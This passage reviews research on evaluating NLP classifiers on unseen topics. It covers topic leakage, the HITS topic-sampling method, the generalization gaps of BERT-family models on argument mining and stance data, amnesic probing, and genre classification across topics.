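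The two versions have different test sentences within a single fold, but over all three folds both cover the whole corpus, so neither has an easier test set overall.

The number of training topics still differs. In this example, the in-topic model learns from eight topics and the cross-topic model from four, and the variety of training data may matter as much as the quantity. In *Diversity Over Size*, Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2022) reached 95 percent of the maximum performance in argument mining with at least 85 percent less training data by composing the training sample carefully and starting from a model already trained on related tasks. If a cross-topic model does worse in the matched design, part of the reason may be that it has seen fewer topics overall.

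Waldis and colleagues also counted how many test items had never occurred in training. For labelling the names of people, places and organisations, 49 percent of items were new in the cross-topic test and 35 percent in the in-topic test. For labelling parts of speech, the figures were 19 and 14 percent. Both tests therefore mix familiar and unfamiliar vocabulary. The generalization gap reflects the difference between these two mixtures, which is smaller than the difference between a test with only familiar vocabulary and a test with none.

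### Class balance

Stab and colleagues gave the training and test sets of each topic the same mix of labels. This is impossible across topics without discarding sentences, because the mix varies from topic to topic. In-topic training therefore gives a model roughly the right label frequencies for the test set, while cross-topic training may give it the wrong ones.

The label mix also makes it hard to compare one unseen topic with another. *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 30 teams built systems to judge whether Arabic tweets were for or against something. One track tested systems on tweets about women driving, after training on topics that included women's empowerment. The other tested them on electric cars and on a school reform called the trimester system, with no similar topics in training. The best score, an average of the F1 scores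 for "favor" and "against", was 0.90 on the related topic and 0.94 on the unrelated ones, although one would expect the related topic to be easier. The same two teams took the top two places in both tracks, and both did better on the unrelated topics.

Albalawi and colleagues suggest that the label mix may be one reason, though they can't isolate its effect. Opinion on women driving was evenly divided, while 70 percent of the tweets about the trimester system were against it. A program that answered "favor" for every tweet on electric cars and "against" for every tweet on the trimester system, without reading any of them, would get 0.60 if the organisers scored both topics together. On women driving, a program that never reads the tweets can do no better than toss a coin, which gives about 0.47. A classifier could not learn from the training data that the trimester system was unpopular, but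 a large language model might have learned it in pre-training.

The results of the competition's ten baseline models are also a reason for caution. Six did worse on the unrelated topics than on the related one, though Albalawi and colleagues mention two that did better. On average, the baselines scored 0.65 on the related topic and 0.64 on the unrelated ones.

### Shared authors and sources

A classifier can score higher by recognising a person whose writing is in both the training and the test set. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) cites research in which such overlap inflated scores on authorship tasks by 5 to 10 percentage points. Fragments of one text can also inflate scores if they are in both sets. *CHiPS* (2026), a study of authorship in Romanian texts, prevents this by assigning each source text to one set before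 cutting it into pieces.

In-topic training and test sets from the UKP corpus share web pages. The corpus comes from 400 pages, averaging about 64 sentences each, and both Stab and colleagues and Waldis and colleagues split the in-topic data by sentence. Nearly every in-topic test sentence therefore comes from a page that the model has partly seen in training. Cross-topic test sentences come from entirely new pages, because each page was collected for one topic. Some of the gap between in-topic and cross-topic scores on this corpus may be due to new authors and websites. Researchers could measure how much by holding out whole pages within each topic.

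In *Topic-Regularized Authorship Representation Learning* (2022), Sawatphol, Chaiwong and colleagues sorted texts by author and topic and made two test sets, one on the training topics and one on new topics. Both sets are supposed to contain only authors who are not in the training data, so a difference between the scores can't come from familiarity with the authors.

### Where the development data come from

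Researchers can't tell from a development set on familiar topics whether a model is learning the shortcut. In the earlier example with topics A and B, the classifier that also uses "because" would score higher only on a development set from a new topic. But researchers must then withhold another topic from training.

Waldis and colleagues accepted that drawback. Stab and colleagues decided when to stop training by checking performance on sentences from the training topics. They also chose settings such as network size in a trial that used all eight topics, including the one they later withheld for testing. The trial gave the cross-topic models some indirect contact with the test topic, but it also favoured settings that work well on familiar topics, so it is hard to say whether it raised or lowered the cross-topic scores overall.

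In the related track of the Arabic competition, the development tweets covered the training topics. In the unrelated track, the organisers reserved the topic of women's empowerment for development, so teams could notice when a system was overfitting to its training topics. This might have contributed to that track's higher scores, even though it left 2,721 tweets for training instead of 3,502.

*ArgBench* (2026) applies the same idea to whole tasks. It fine-tunes a large language model on a collection of argumentation tasks, holding out one task for testing and another for validation. The test task may still share topics with the training tasks, since different tasks can use texts about the same controversy.

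### Topic leakage

All of these designs assume that a topic with a new name is new. Sawatphol, Chaiwong and colleagues noticed that this was often false in their collection of fan fiction, stories that amateurs write about existing characters. Each source story counts as a topic, so "Captain America" could be in the training set and "Doctor Strange" in the test set. But both are Marvel heroes, and the paper's excerpts from the two topics both mention Thor and Tony.

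Their results on other data hint that such overlap matters. They used one of their models to search for texts by the same author and recorded how often one appeared among the eight closest matches. On Amazon reviews, with only four training topics, the rate was 93.5 percent for familiar topics and 69.9 percent for new ones. On Reddit, with 4,849 training topics, the drop was smaller, from 30.0 to 25.3 percent. The researchers suspect that when thousands of topics are divided at random, many test topics closely resemble a training topic. That is plausible, but learning from thousands of topics may also have made the model better at ignoring them, and the Reddit task was much harder even on familiar topics.

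A good authorship verification system should recognise an author's style whatever the subject. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong, 2024) defines topic leakage as unintended sharing of information between training topics and supposedly unseen test topics. In randomly chosen fan fiction, the most similar pair was *X-Men: Evolution* in training and *X-Men: The Movie* in testing, with a similarity of 0.971 out of a maximum of 1. *Star Wars* and *Star Wars: The Clone Wars* reached 0.961.

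Their remedy, Heterogeneity-Informed Topic Sampling (HITS), selects a smaller set of topics that are unlike one another before anyone divides the data:

1. Convert each text into a list of numbers with SentenceBERT, a model that gives texts with similar meanings similar numbers. Average the lists within each topic to get one list per topic.
2. Start with the topic that has the lowest average similarity to all the others.
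3. Compare every remaining topic with the topics selected so far and calculate its leakage score, which is its mean similarity to them multiplied by its maximum similarity.
4. Add the topic with the lowest leakage score, recalculate the scores, and repeat until the set has the desired number of topics. Discard the rest.

The leakage score multiplies a candidate topic's mean similarity by its maximum similarity to penalize candidates that closely resemble a single topic already in the set. Suppose the set has two topics. A candidate with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to them has a mean of 0.7 and a leakage score of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. A candidate with similarities of 0.7 and 0.7 has the same mean but a score of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so HITS selects it over the first.

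The score can still select a topic that is very similar to one already selected. A candidate with similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 would score 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and rank ahead of both other candidates, even though it is as close to one selected topic as the candidate that ranked last. A strict limit on the maximum similarity would prevent this. The problem seems not to have mattered much in the fan fiction data, because the most similar pair after HITS, the television series *Girl Meets World* and *One Tree Hill*, had a similarity of only 0.872.

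### Does HITS work?

Sawatphol and colleagues compared one HITS selection of 70 topics with five random selections of the same size. They divided each selection into ten folds, with different topics in each, and tested on each fold after training on the other nine.

One of their five systems was designed to rely on topic. It masked the most frequent words, which are mostly grammatical, and compared the remaining words of the two texts. If HITS reduces leakage, this system's score should fall the most. The other systems compared short sequences of characters (character n-grams), measured how well one text helps to compress the other (PPM), or used neural networks (LUAR and O2D2). The overall score is the average of four performance measures, each with a maximum of 1.

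| System | Random topics | HITS topics | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character n-grams | 0.927 | 0.926 | 0.001 |
| PPM | 0.926 | 0.913 | 0.013 |
| LUAR | 0.889 | 0.887 | 0.002 |
| Topic-bound system | 0.874 | 0.852 | 0.022 |
| O2D2 | 0.671 | 0.648 | 0.023 |

The topic-bound system's scores fell more than those of the character n-grams, which barely changed. O2D2's scores fell as much as the topic-bound system's, but they varied so widely between folds that the drop was not statistically significant.

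More notably, the topic-bound system still scored 0.852. Either a lot of leakage remains, or topic words help in this task even when the topics are new. There is good reason to suspect the second explanation. An argument classifier has to learn in training that "wage" goes with a label, whereas a verification system compares two texts at test time. If two stories by one author share more content words than two stories by different authors, counting shared words will work even on a topic the system has never seen. Removing that advantage requires controlling which texts are paired, as in the same-conversation training comparisons described earlier. The masked texts may also retain some style, since authors have favourite nouns and verbs.

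Sawatphol and colleagues also argue that leakage makes it harder to choose the best system, because the ranking then depends on which topics are in the test set. They compared the rankings of the five systems between every pair of folds using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The average correlation was 0.92 with HITS and 0.86 with random topics, and the averages for the five random selections ranged from 0.81 to 0.89.

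With five systems, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.90, so the improvement is from slightly more than one such swap per pair of folds to slightly less than one. Much of it probably involves the top two systems, character n-grams and PPM, which were practically tied on random topics but differed by 0.013 under HITS. That is a useful but modest result for someone choosing between the two.

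HITS is also sensitive to the number of topics selected. Its correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.93 with 50 to 90 topics but fell to 0.84 with 100, below the average for random selection at 70 topics. Sawatphol and colleagues attribute the drop to a HITS selection of so many topics being nearly as homogeneous as a random one, but their measurements don't support this. At 100 topics, the mean similarity between training and test topics was 0.801 with HITS and 0.864 with random selection, almost as large a difference as at 50 topics (0.766 and 0.836). The HITS selection of 100 topics was less homogeneous than the random selection of 50, so something other than topic similarity must also affect how stable the rankings are.

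The choice of text representation matters even more. With two older topic-modelling methods in place of SentenceBERT, the rank correlation was 0.78 and 0.65, both worse than random selection. Those methods may be poor at measuring similarity. But anyone who applies HITS to new data has to choose a representation and a number of topics, and either choice can cancel the benefit.

### The RAVEN benchmark and later work

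Sawatphol and colleagues released their HITS and random selections as a benchmark called RAVEN. Its "topic shortcut test" trains and tests a system on each selection and takes the absolute difference between the two average scores. A large difference is meant to indicate that the system relies on topic. Both scores come from cross-topic tests, one with more leakage than the other, so this difference is not the generalization gap.

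By this test, the results above would make O2D2 look as dependent on topic as the system built to depend on it. That conclusion would be unreliable because O2D2's scores were so erratic, so the difference in scores between the two selections needs an estimate of its uncertainty. A small difference wouldn't show that a system is independent of topic either, because the system could exploit shared content words equally well on both selections. Sawatphol and colleagues mention a harder test in which authors swap topics between training and testing.

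HITS also needs many labelled topics, because it discards most of them. The UKP corpus has only eight, which leaves few to discard. Sawatphol and colleagues did not test HITS on groups created by a topic model.

Researchers still use the original fan fiction test, in which both the authors and the source stories are new. Kirby (2026), in *Contrastive Learning for Authorship Verification*, used this test and also kept the validation authors and source stories out of the training data. Kirby built the same-author validation pairs from different source stories, so that a shared setting could not give those pairs away. But the source stories are separated by name, so one X-Men series could be in training and another in testing. Test accuracy rose from 92.6 to 98.4 percent as the limit on each text increased from 512 to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the training batches grew. Longer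 excerpts contain more evidence of style, but also more content.

Other recent work on verification uses German texts. *GerAV* (2026) found that F1 was on average 0.06 higher when the test texts came from the same domain than when they came from different domains, and concluded that its models rely partly on content. *When Writing Style Drifts* (2026) argues that changes of genre and time have received less attention than changes of topic. Its benchmark tests the effects of both, as well as the effects of AI-assisted writing, which earlier research suggests can make different authors' writing look alike.

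## How the gap differs between language models on argument data

Language models trained on the same data and tested on the same splits can have very different generalization gaps. The most detailed comparison is *Dive into the Chasm*, in which Waldis and colleagues ran eight models on the UKP corpus with the matched folds described above, and then four larger ones. All twelve models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. It is still an open question whether anything about how a model was built explains its gap.

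### Fine-tuned models

Waldis and colleagues fine-tuned five models to label each sentence as a supporting argument, an opposing argument or no argument. The scores in this section are macro F1 on a scale from 0 to 100 unless stated otherwise.

| Model | Pre-training task | Pre-training text | In-topic | Cross-topic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | restoring damaged text | 160 GB | 69.8 | 61.9 | 7.9 |
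| BERT | predicting hidden words, judging whether one sentence follows another | 16 GB | 67.2 | 56.6 | 10.6 |
| DeBERTa | predicting hidden words | 80 GB | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.2 |
| RoBERTa | predicting hidden words | 160 GB | 68.9 | 55.5 | 13.4 |
| ALBERT | predicting hidden words, judging the order of two sentences | 16 GB | 55.4 | 51.4 | 4.0 |

Four of the five models score within three points of one another in-topic. A developer who had only those scores would probably choose DeBERTa, which comes third on new topics, six points behind BART.

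ALBERT has the smallest gap but also the lowest score in both tests, so the small gap is not a good reason to choose it. Its low in-topic score leaves less room for a drop, but that explains only part of the small gap. A program that always answers "no argument" scores 24. When the topics are new, ALBERT loses about 13 percent of its in-topic lead over that program, while DeBERTa and RoBERTa lose about 30 percent.

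ALBERT's in-topic score is odd, however, because fine-tuning raised it only 0.6 points above the score of a probe on the same model, while the other four models gained between 9 and 17 points. Each score is an average of nine runs, covering three folds with three random seeds each. If two or three of those runs had failed and always predicted "no argument", they could have pulled a score in the high sixties down to 55. This is a guess, but if it is right, ALBERT's gap is small because of failed training runs.

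The gaps for BERT and RoBERTa seem reproducible. Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2023), in *How to Handle Different Types of Out-of-Distribution Scenarios in Computational Argumentation?*, found gaps of 9.8 points for BERT and 14.1 for RoBERTa on the UKP corpus. Their earlier study used the same kind of split, and both gaps are within a point of the later figures. They also measured three other argument tasks and included DeBERTa-v3, a successor to DeBERTa. The table gives the gap for each task.

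| Task | Topics | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two arguments | 22 | 12.4 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Supporting, opposing or no argument (UKP) | 8 | 9.8 | 14.1 | 11.2 |
| Deciding whether two arguments are similar | 28 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| Deciding whether a sentence is relevant evidence | 118 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.3 |

The gap depends more on the task than on the model. RoBERTa has the largest gap on two tasks and BERT on the other two, so neither generalizes consistently worse than the other. The evidence task has by far the most topics and the smallest gaps for two of the three models. Topic leakage could explain this, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

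### Probes on frozen models

Waldis and colleagues trained probes on eight models to find out how much of the gap exists before fine-tuning. The models included ELECTRA, which learned in pre-training to spot words that another network had swapped, and GPT-2, which learned to predict the next word. They also included GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same list of numbers in every context.

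One of the probes' four tasks was the same three-label task, which the researchers call stance detection. The other three were labeling names and similar expressions (such as persons, places and sums of money), parts of speech, and grammatical relations between words. The average gap was 11.0 points for stance, 4.5 for names, 1.2 for grammatical relations and 0.5 for parts of speech. This is roughly what one would expect if topic-specific vocabulary causes the gap, since grammar changes little between topics.

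The figure for names is misleading, though. It is an average over 17 labels, and the published results for individual labels show that nearly all of the gap comes from one of them, sums of money. DeBERTa's F1 on that label fell from 96.5 in-topic to 0 cross-topic, which accounts for 5.7 points of its 6.4-point average gap. For ALBERT, the label accounts for 2.3 of 2.8 points. More than half of the sums of money in the corpus come from a single topic (presumably the minimum wage), so a probe that has not trained on that topic has seen few examples of the label. The gap on this label therefore reflects a shortage of training examples and is little evidence of how the models handle unfamiliar names. On the eight other labels that the probes could recognise at all, DeBERTa lost an average of 1.7 points and ALBERT 1.0.

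In both tests, the probes did worse on items that never occurred in their training data. For names, scores on these items were 6.0 points below the overall average in-topic and 5.3 points below it cross-topic. For parts of speech, they were 15.8 and 14.0 points below. So the probes handled new words no worse when the topic was also new, and the cross-topic test just contains more of them.

The stance probes are the most relevant to the topic-word shortcut. Waldis and colleagues repeated them on a second dataset, which has 51,284 tweets about five financial topics. Each tweet is labelled support, refute, comment or unrelated.

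| Model | UKP in-topic | UKP cross-topic | UKP gap | Tweets in-topic | Tweets cross-topic | Tweets gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 60.8 | 44.4 | 16.4 | 51.9 | 47.2 | 4.7 |
| DeBERTa | 59.8 | 45.8 | 14.0 | 49.5 | 35.7 | 13.8 |
| BERT | 56.9 | 43.0 | 13.9 | 47.4 | 32.1 | 15.3 |
| GPT-2 | 51.1 | 38.4 | 12.7 | 40.8 | 32.6 | 8.2 |
| RoBERTa | 51.8 | 40.1 | 11.7 | 37.0 | 37.8 | −0.8 |
| ALBERT | 54.8 | 45.9 | 8.9 | 57.3 | 32.8 | 24.5 |
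| GloVe | 41.6 | 34.1 | 7.5 | 45.2 | 34.2 | 11.0 |
| ELECTRA | 46.6 | 43.1 | 3.5 | 35.1 | 36.7 | −1.6 |

Waldis and colleagues say the second dataset confirms their findings. On both datasets, stance has a much larger average gap than the grammatical tasks, but the models with the largest gaps differ. ALBERT goes from the third-smallest gap to the largest, and BART from the largest to the third-smallest. The rank correlation between the models' gaps on the two datasets is only about 0.2. ELECTRA has the smallest gap on both, but its in-topic scores are also the lowest or second-lowest.

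The probes also do not predict how models perform after fine-tuning. BART has the largest probe gap on the UKP corpus but the second-smallest gap once fine-tuned, because fine-tuning adds 17.5 points to its cross-topic score and only 9.0 to its in-topic score. Fine-tuned BART also did best on new topics, but choosing a model by its probe gap would have ruled it out.

### Larger models

Waldis and colleagues also trained probes on two versions of Pythia, an open research model with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and two versions of Meta's Llama-2, which has 13 billion. One version of Pythia was trained on a copy of its training text with duplicate passages removed, and one version of Llama-2 was trained further as a chatbot.

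| Model | Stance in-topic | Stance cross-topic | Stance gap | Average gap, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 65.2 | 41.6 | 23.6 | 8.8 |
| Pythia, deduplicated | 66.1 | 50.4 | 15.7 | 6.2 |
| Llama-2 | 66.8 | 44.2 | 22.6 | 7.2 |
| Llama-2 Chat | 67.2 | 43.2 | 24.0 | 8.7 |

On stance, all four larger models beat every smaller model in-topic, but only the deduplicated Pythia beats ALBERT's 45.9 cross-topic, and ALBERT has 12 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Pythia. Size may have helped in only one test because a larger representation gives a linear classifier more cues to choose from, including some that are specific to the training topics, but Waldis and colleagues did not test this explanation. The averages are also less certain because the published scores for names are identical for Llama-2 and BART in both tests, which may be a copying error.

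Model size seems to help more with fine-tuning, up to a point. In the 2023 study, Waldis and colleagues trained larger models on the UKP corpus by updating only a small fraction of the weights. The cross-topic score rose from 73.4 for the base version of DeBERTa-v3 (86 million parameters) to 78.7 for the large version (300 million). Two models with 3 billion parameters, T5 and Flan-T5, scored 75.7 and 78.5. All four scores come from a prompt-based form of fine-tuning (explained below), so they aren't comparable with those in the first table.

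### Erasing topic-specificity from a model

A gap alone doesn't show that a model depends on topic-specific vocabulary. To test that, Waldis and colleagues used a method introduced in *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020). The method erases one property from a model's internal representation and measures how much worse the model then does at a task.

Researchers erase information from a representation to test whether the model uses it, since a representation can contain information that the model never uses. For example, Elazar and colleagues trained a probe on BERT to tell whether a word begins a phrase. The probe was right 85 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for always giving the more common answer. Yet when they erased this information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words rose slightly, from 94.0 to 94.2 percent.

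Waldis and colleagues applied the method to topic-specificity in four steps:

1. Compute each word's topic-specificity with the log-odds ratio, and sort the words into three classes: low, medium and high.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict a word's class from its representation h. The classifier's weights identify the directions in which the classes differ.
3. Remove those directions from h. For a single direction w of length 1, the new representation is h′ = h − (w·h)w.
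4. Train the probe on h′ and compare its score with that of a probe trained on h.

For example, let h = (3, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8). Then w·h = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, and h′ = (3 − 1.56, 1 − 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08). Since w·h′ = 0, a linear classifier can no longer learn anything from the direction w. Real representations have hundreds of numbers, so removing one direction leaves most of the content.

Step 4 changes what the method measures. Elazar and colleagues left BERT's word-prediction layer unchanged, so they measured whether the existing model relied on the property. Waldis and colleagues trained a new probe after the removal, and a new probe can learn to use other cues instead. A drop in its score therefore means that the remaining information could not replace what they removed.

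GloVe and RoBERTa lost the most on all tasks, and the largest loss was GloVe's 34.6 points on parts of speech. DeBERTa and ELECTRA also lost significantly. BERT, ALBERT, BART and GPT-2 lost little, and BART even gained 3.2 points on grammatical relations. Waldis and colleagues conclude that models with more varied pre-training depend less on topic-specific vocabulary, but they attribute GPT-2's small losses to its low initial scores.

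For the models that lost the most, the gap also tended to narrow on names and stance. Losing a topic shortcut would narrow the gap, because it should lower in-topic scores more than cross-topic scores. But any damage that pushes both scores towards the bottom of the scale would narrow it too.

### What the procedure erased

The low class consists of rare words, the medium class of very common words such as "as", "on", "some" and "how", and the high class of topic words, so the three classes do not form a scale from general to topic-specific. A classifier that separates them must learn to tell common words from rare ones, and grammatical words from nouns. Removing the directions it uses could therefore remove information about word frequency and part of speech, which could make a part-of-speech probe do badly.

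RoBERTa's results on individual labels support this suspicion. In the in-topic test, its F1 fell by 98.1 points on ordinal numbers such as "first" and by 90.6 on nationalities and religious or political groups. It fell by only 2.7 points on organisations and 0.6 on persons, which Waldis and colleagues name as the labels with topic-specific terms. If the procedure had mainly erased topic vocabulary, F1 should have fallen more on those two labels than on ordinals, because people use words like "first" on every topic. Ordinals and nationalities account for about 11 of the nearly 14 points that RoBERTa lost on names.

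As a control, Waldis and colleagues removed random information instead of topic-specificity. Where erasing topic-specificity clearly hurt performance, removing random information hurt less, so RoBERTa's losses are not just due to a smaller representation. But the control can't be used to tell which property made the erased directions important. Separating topic from frequency would require comparing topic-specific and general words that are equally common.

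The same control casts doubt on the gains, because removing random information could improve a score even more than erasing topic-specificity did. Waldis and colleagues suggest that any removal can act as regularization, making it harder for the probe to fit accidental patterns. BART's 3.2-point gain is therefore not evidence that topic information had been lowering its score.

Erasing a frequency-related direction could harm a model much more than erasing a random one, even if the model uses no topic shortcut. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, studied a few positions in the representations of BERT and RoBERTa that have unusually large weights. The values at these positions correlate with how often a word occurred in pre-training. Disabling two of them in a BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows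 from another reduced its accuracy from 84.5 to 58.4 percent, while disabling two random positions made no difference. But BERT has such positions too and lost little in the amnesic test, so they can't be the only reason RoBERTa lost so much.

The method may also remove other information along with the intended property. Elazar and colleagues repeat steps 2 and 3 until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common class, which can take hundreds of directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated some of the original experiments. Erasing grammatical relations from BERT took 779 directions and left its word predictions 8.7 percent accurate. Removing the same number of random directions left them only 4.7 percent accurate, so the experiment gave no evidence about grammatical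 relations in particular.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues got clearer results with two newer methods. One of them, mean projection, uses the difference between a class's average representation and that of all other classes, so it needs only one direction per class. It left word predictions 79.5 percent accurate, compared with 94.0 percent after an equal number of random removals. The problem is probably milder for topic-specificity, which has three classes instead of 41. But even a more precise method would erase topic and frequency together, because the classes themselves mix the two.

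### After fine-tuning

All these amnesic results are for pre-trained models. When Waldis and colleagues repeated the removal on fine-tuned models, the average effect was at most 3.5 points on any of the three linguistic tasks. Fine-tuning had already lowered the part-of-speech scores by about 30 points, which left less room for the removal to lower them further, so the small effect doesn't mean that fine-tuning had stopped the models from relying on topic words.

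Waldis and colleagues also report that in-topic fine-tuning erases more linguistic information than cross-topic fine-tuning, with average losses of 20.4 and 17.1 points. Their averages for RoBERTa don't match its task scores, and the overall losses are 21.5 and 18.3 when recomputed from those scores. ALBERT accounts for almost all of the difference. Without ALBERT, the losses are 19.2 and 18.9, and BART and DeBERTa lost more in cross-topic fine-tuning.

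### Possible causes of the differences

Waldis and colleagues propose that varied pre-training tasks, certain design features and deduplicated text make models more robust to new topics. They don't claim to have shown causation, which would require them to pre-train models that differ in only one respect.

The fine-tuned gaps fit the first proposal. BART, BERT and ALBERT, which were pre-trained to do more than predict single hidden words, all have smaller gaps than RoBERTa and DeBERTa. But if the pre-training task made no difference, these three of the five models would still have the smallest gaps one time in ten. The models also differ in other ways, such as RoBERTa being pre-trained on ten times as much text as BERT. The probe gaps fit the proposal less well. On the tweets, ALBERT and BERT have the two largest probe gaps, while RoBERTa has none. ELECTRA, whose pre-training also concerned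 single words, has the smallest probe gap on both datasets.

The evidence that design features narrow the gap is weaker. Waldis and colleagues use the term "architectural regularization" for several unrelated features, such as ALBERT's reuse of the same weights in every layer and DeBERTa's separate treatment of a word's content and its position. Models with these features had higher cross-topic scores on average over the four probing tasks, but they also had higher in-topic scores, so they did better at probing in general. DeBERTa has the largest gap of the five fine-tuned models.

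The evidence is strongest for deduplication, because the two Pythia models have the same design and size. Removing duplicates raised the stance score by 0.9 points in-topic and 8.8 points cross-topic, as expected if the model relied less on topic. But this is only one pair of models, and nobody has shown why duplicates would make a model rely more on topic words.

Pre-training alone does not determine the size of the gap. In the 2023 study, Waldis and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with prompt-based fine-tuning, starting from the same pre-trained weights. The prompt-based version puts the sentence into a template like "The attitude of [sentence] is [blank] regarding [topic]", has the model fill in the blank, and adds up the model's scores for the words associated with each label. Because it classifies with the existing word-prediction layer instead of a new output layer, the model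 can use what it learned in pre-training both to read the sentence and to choose a label.

On the UKP corpus, this reduced RoBERTa's gap from 14.1 to 6.5 points, DeBERTa-v3's from 11.2 to 4.3 and BERT's from 9.8 to 7.9. The gaps shrank mostly because the models improved on new topics. RoBERTa, for example, gained 9.1 points cross-topic and 1.5 in-topic. RoBERTa had a larger gap than BERT with one training method and a smaller gap with the other, so which of the two is more robust depends on how they were trained.

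BERT and ALBERT, which were pre-trained on sentence-level as well as word-level tasks, gained little from prompts or did worse with them, while models pre-trained only on word-level tasks generally gained more. The benefit of prompts also depends on the task. When the models had to choose the better of two arguments, prompts reduced RoBERTa's gap from 13.1 to 10.6 points but increased DeBERTa-v3's from 10.6 to 11.8.

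Prompt-based fine-tuning did better on new topics than ordinary fine-tuning, but not by removing topic information. When Waldis and colleagues plotted the representations layer by layer, the prompt-based model seemed to keep more information about topics than the ordinary one. A plot is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with Elazar and colleagues' point that a model can contain information without relying on it.

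Another option is to add pre-training for the task itself. Feger and colleagues tested four models across 17 datasets. One of them, WRAP, had extra training to represent similar forms of argument closer together and dissimilar ones farther apart. When trained on one dataset and tested on another, WRAP averaged 61, compared with 56 to 58 for the other three. When trained on 16 datasets and tested on the remaining one, it averaged 66, followed by RoBERTa with 65.

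WRAP is built for arguments on Twitter, and about half of its small lead over RoBERTa in that second experiment comes from the only dataset of tweets. The definition of an argument changed along with the topics in these experiments, so they measure generalization to new definitions as well as new topics.

### Newer models

Comparable measurements on newer models are hard to find because most recent studies don't run both in-topic and cross-topic tests. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 instructions and UKP sentences but no training examples. It reached an F1 of 77.3, well above BART's cross-topic 61.9, but it has no in-topic score for comparison because it wasn't trained on any of the topics. The large DeBERTa-v3, a far smaller model than GPT-5.2, did about as well on new topics after prompt-based fine-tuning,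 though the two studies used different samples.

*ArgBench* tests five families of large language models on 46 tasks and finds that transfer to new tasks remains difficult. Its tasks can share topics, so the Arabic competition is closer to a cross-topic comparison. Albalawi and colleagues fine-tuned seven smaller models with identical settings, and the results differed widely. MARBERT, an Arabic model, scored 7.7 points higher on the unrelated topics than on the related one, while multilingual BERT scored 7.5 points lower. Without scores on the training topics, we cannot tell which of the two has the larger generalization gap.

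## Genre classification and prompted language models

A text's genre is the kind of text it is, such as a news report or a product review. Testing genre classifiers on new topics is difficult because collections of different genres don't share topic labels. For example, Amazon sorts its reviews by product, while Wikipedia uses its own categories. In *BERT Goes Off-Topic* (2023), Dmitri Roussinov and Serge Sharoff used a topic model to describe texts from these sources with the same set of topics. With Nadezhda Puchnina, they later applied the same method to large language models that learn from examples in a prompt.

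### Splitting texts with a topic model

Roussinov and Sharoff trained their topic model on 2.3 million web pages from British sites. It produced 25 topics, which they named after inspecting the keywords and some documents. The keywords for "sports", for instance, include "game", "club", "team" and "players". The model gives every document a score for each topic.

The texts to classify came from six sources, one for each genre:

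| Genre | Source | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | partisan news articles | 126,755 |
| Instruction | StackExchange, a question-and-answer website | 127,472 |
| News | newswire archive | 16,389 |
| Personal | blogs | 16,432 |
| Information | Wikipedia | 97,575 |
| Review | Amazon | 1,302,495 |

For the topic of sports, the researchers built three sets:

1. The on-topic training set has the N texts of each genre with the highest sports scores.
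2. The off-topic training set has the N texts of each genre with the lowest sports scores.
3. The test set has 300 other texts of each genre that score high on sports.

They trained one classifier on each of the two training sets and tested both on the same texts. They did this for all 25 topics, with N set to 30, 100 and 1,000. So the on-topic score is an in-topic score, and the off-topic score is a cross-topic score.

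Both training sets have the same size and the same mix of genres, a control that many argument-mining splits lack. Every text in the on-topic set is about sports, so "team" does little to separate reviews from news. The off-topic set can cover any other subject, and in this collection reviews lean towards entertainment and the arts, while news leans towards markets and politics. The gap in test scores therefore combines two effects. After off-topic training, the classifier is tested on unfamiliar words, and topic words were also more useful for telling genres apart during that training.

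Taking equal numbers of texts from each genre also has a drawback. With N at 1,000, the on-topic training and test sets use 1,300 texts per genre. That is 0.1 percent of the reviews but 8 percent of the news reports, so some of the "on-topic" news reports may have little to do with the topic.

### How much fine-tuned models lost

The researchers fine-tuned the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on passages of 1,000 characters. These are the F1 scores, averaged over the 25 topics:

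| Model | Training texts per genre | On-topic | Off-topic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 30 | 77.0 | 52.1 | 24.9 |
| RoBERTa | 100 | 91.0 | 61.2 | 29.8 |
| RoBERTa | 1,000 | 94.9 | 78.8 | 16.1 |
| BERT | 30 | 79.5 | 49.9 | 29.6 |
| BERT | 100 | 84.9 | 55.6 | 29.3 |
| BERT | 1,000 | 85.1 | 68.8 | 16.3 |

Roussinov and Sharoff describe the drop as 20 to 30 points, which slightly overstates it for the largest training sets. RoBERTa scored higher on familiar topics with 100 training texts per genre (91.0) than on unfamiliar topics with 1,000 (78.8).

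The off-topic loss varied widely between topics. With 1,000 texts per genre, RoBERTa lost only 2 points on geography (97.3 to 95.3) but 34 on software (96.0 to 62.3) and 33 on one of the two political topics. A topic's loss also changed with the number of texts. With 30 per genre, the loss on geography was 29 points. On sports, software and the arts, the off-topic score was slightly lower with 1,000 texts per genre than with 100. This might mean the extra data strengthened misleading cues, as the theory allows, but it happened on only three of 25 topics and could be chance.

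One of the 25 "topics" has keywords that are mostly years and month names, left over from dates on web pages. The topic model assigned it to short documents with little other content, yet RoBERTa still lost 19 points on it. A split made with a topic model tests whether a classifier can handle a different vocabulary, which need not correspond to what a reader would call a topic.

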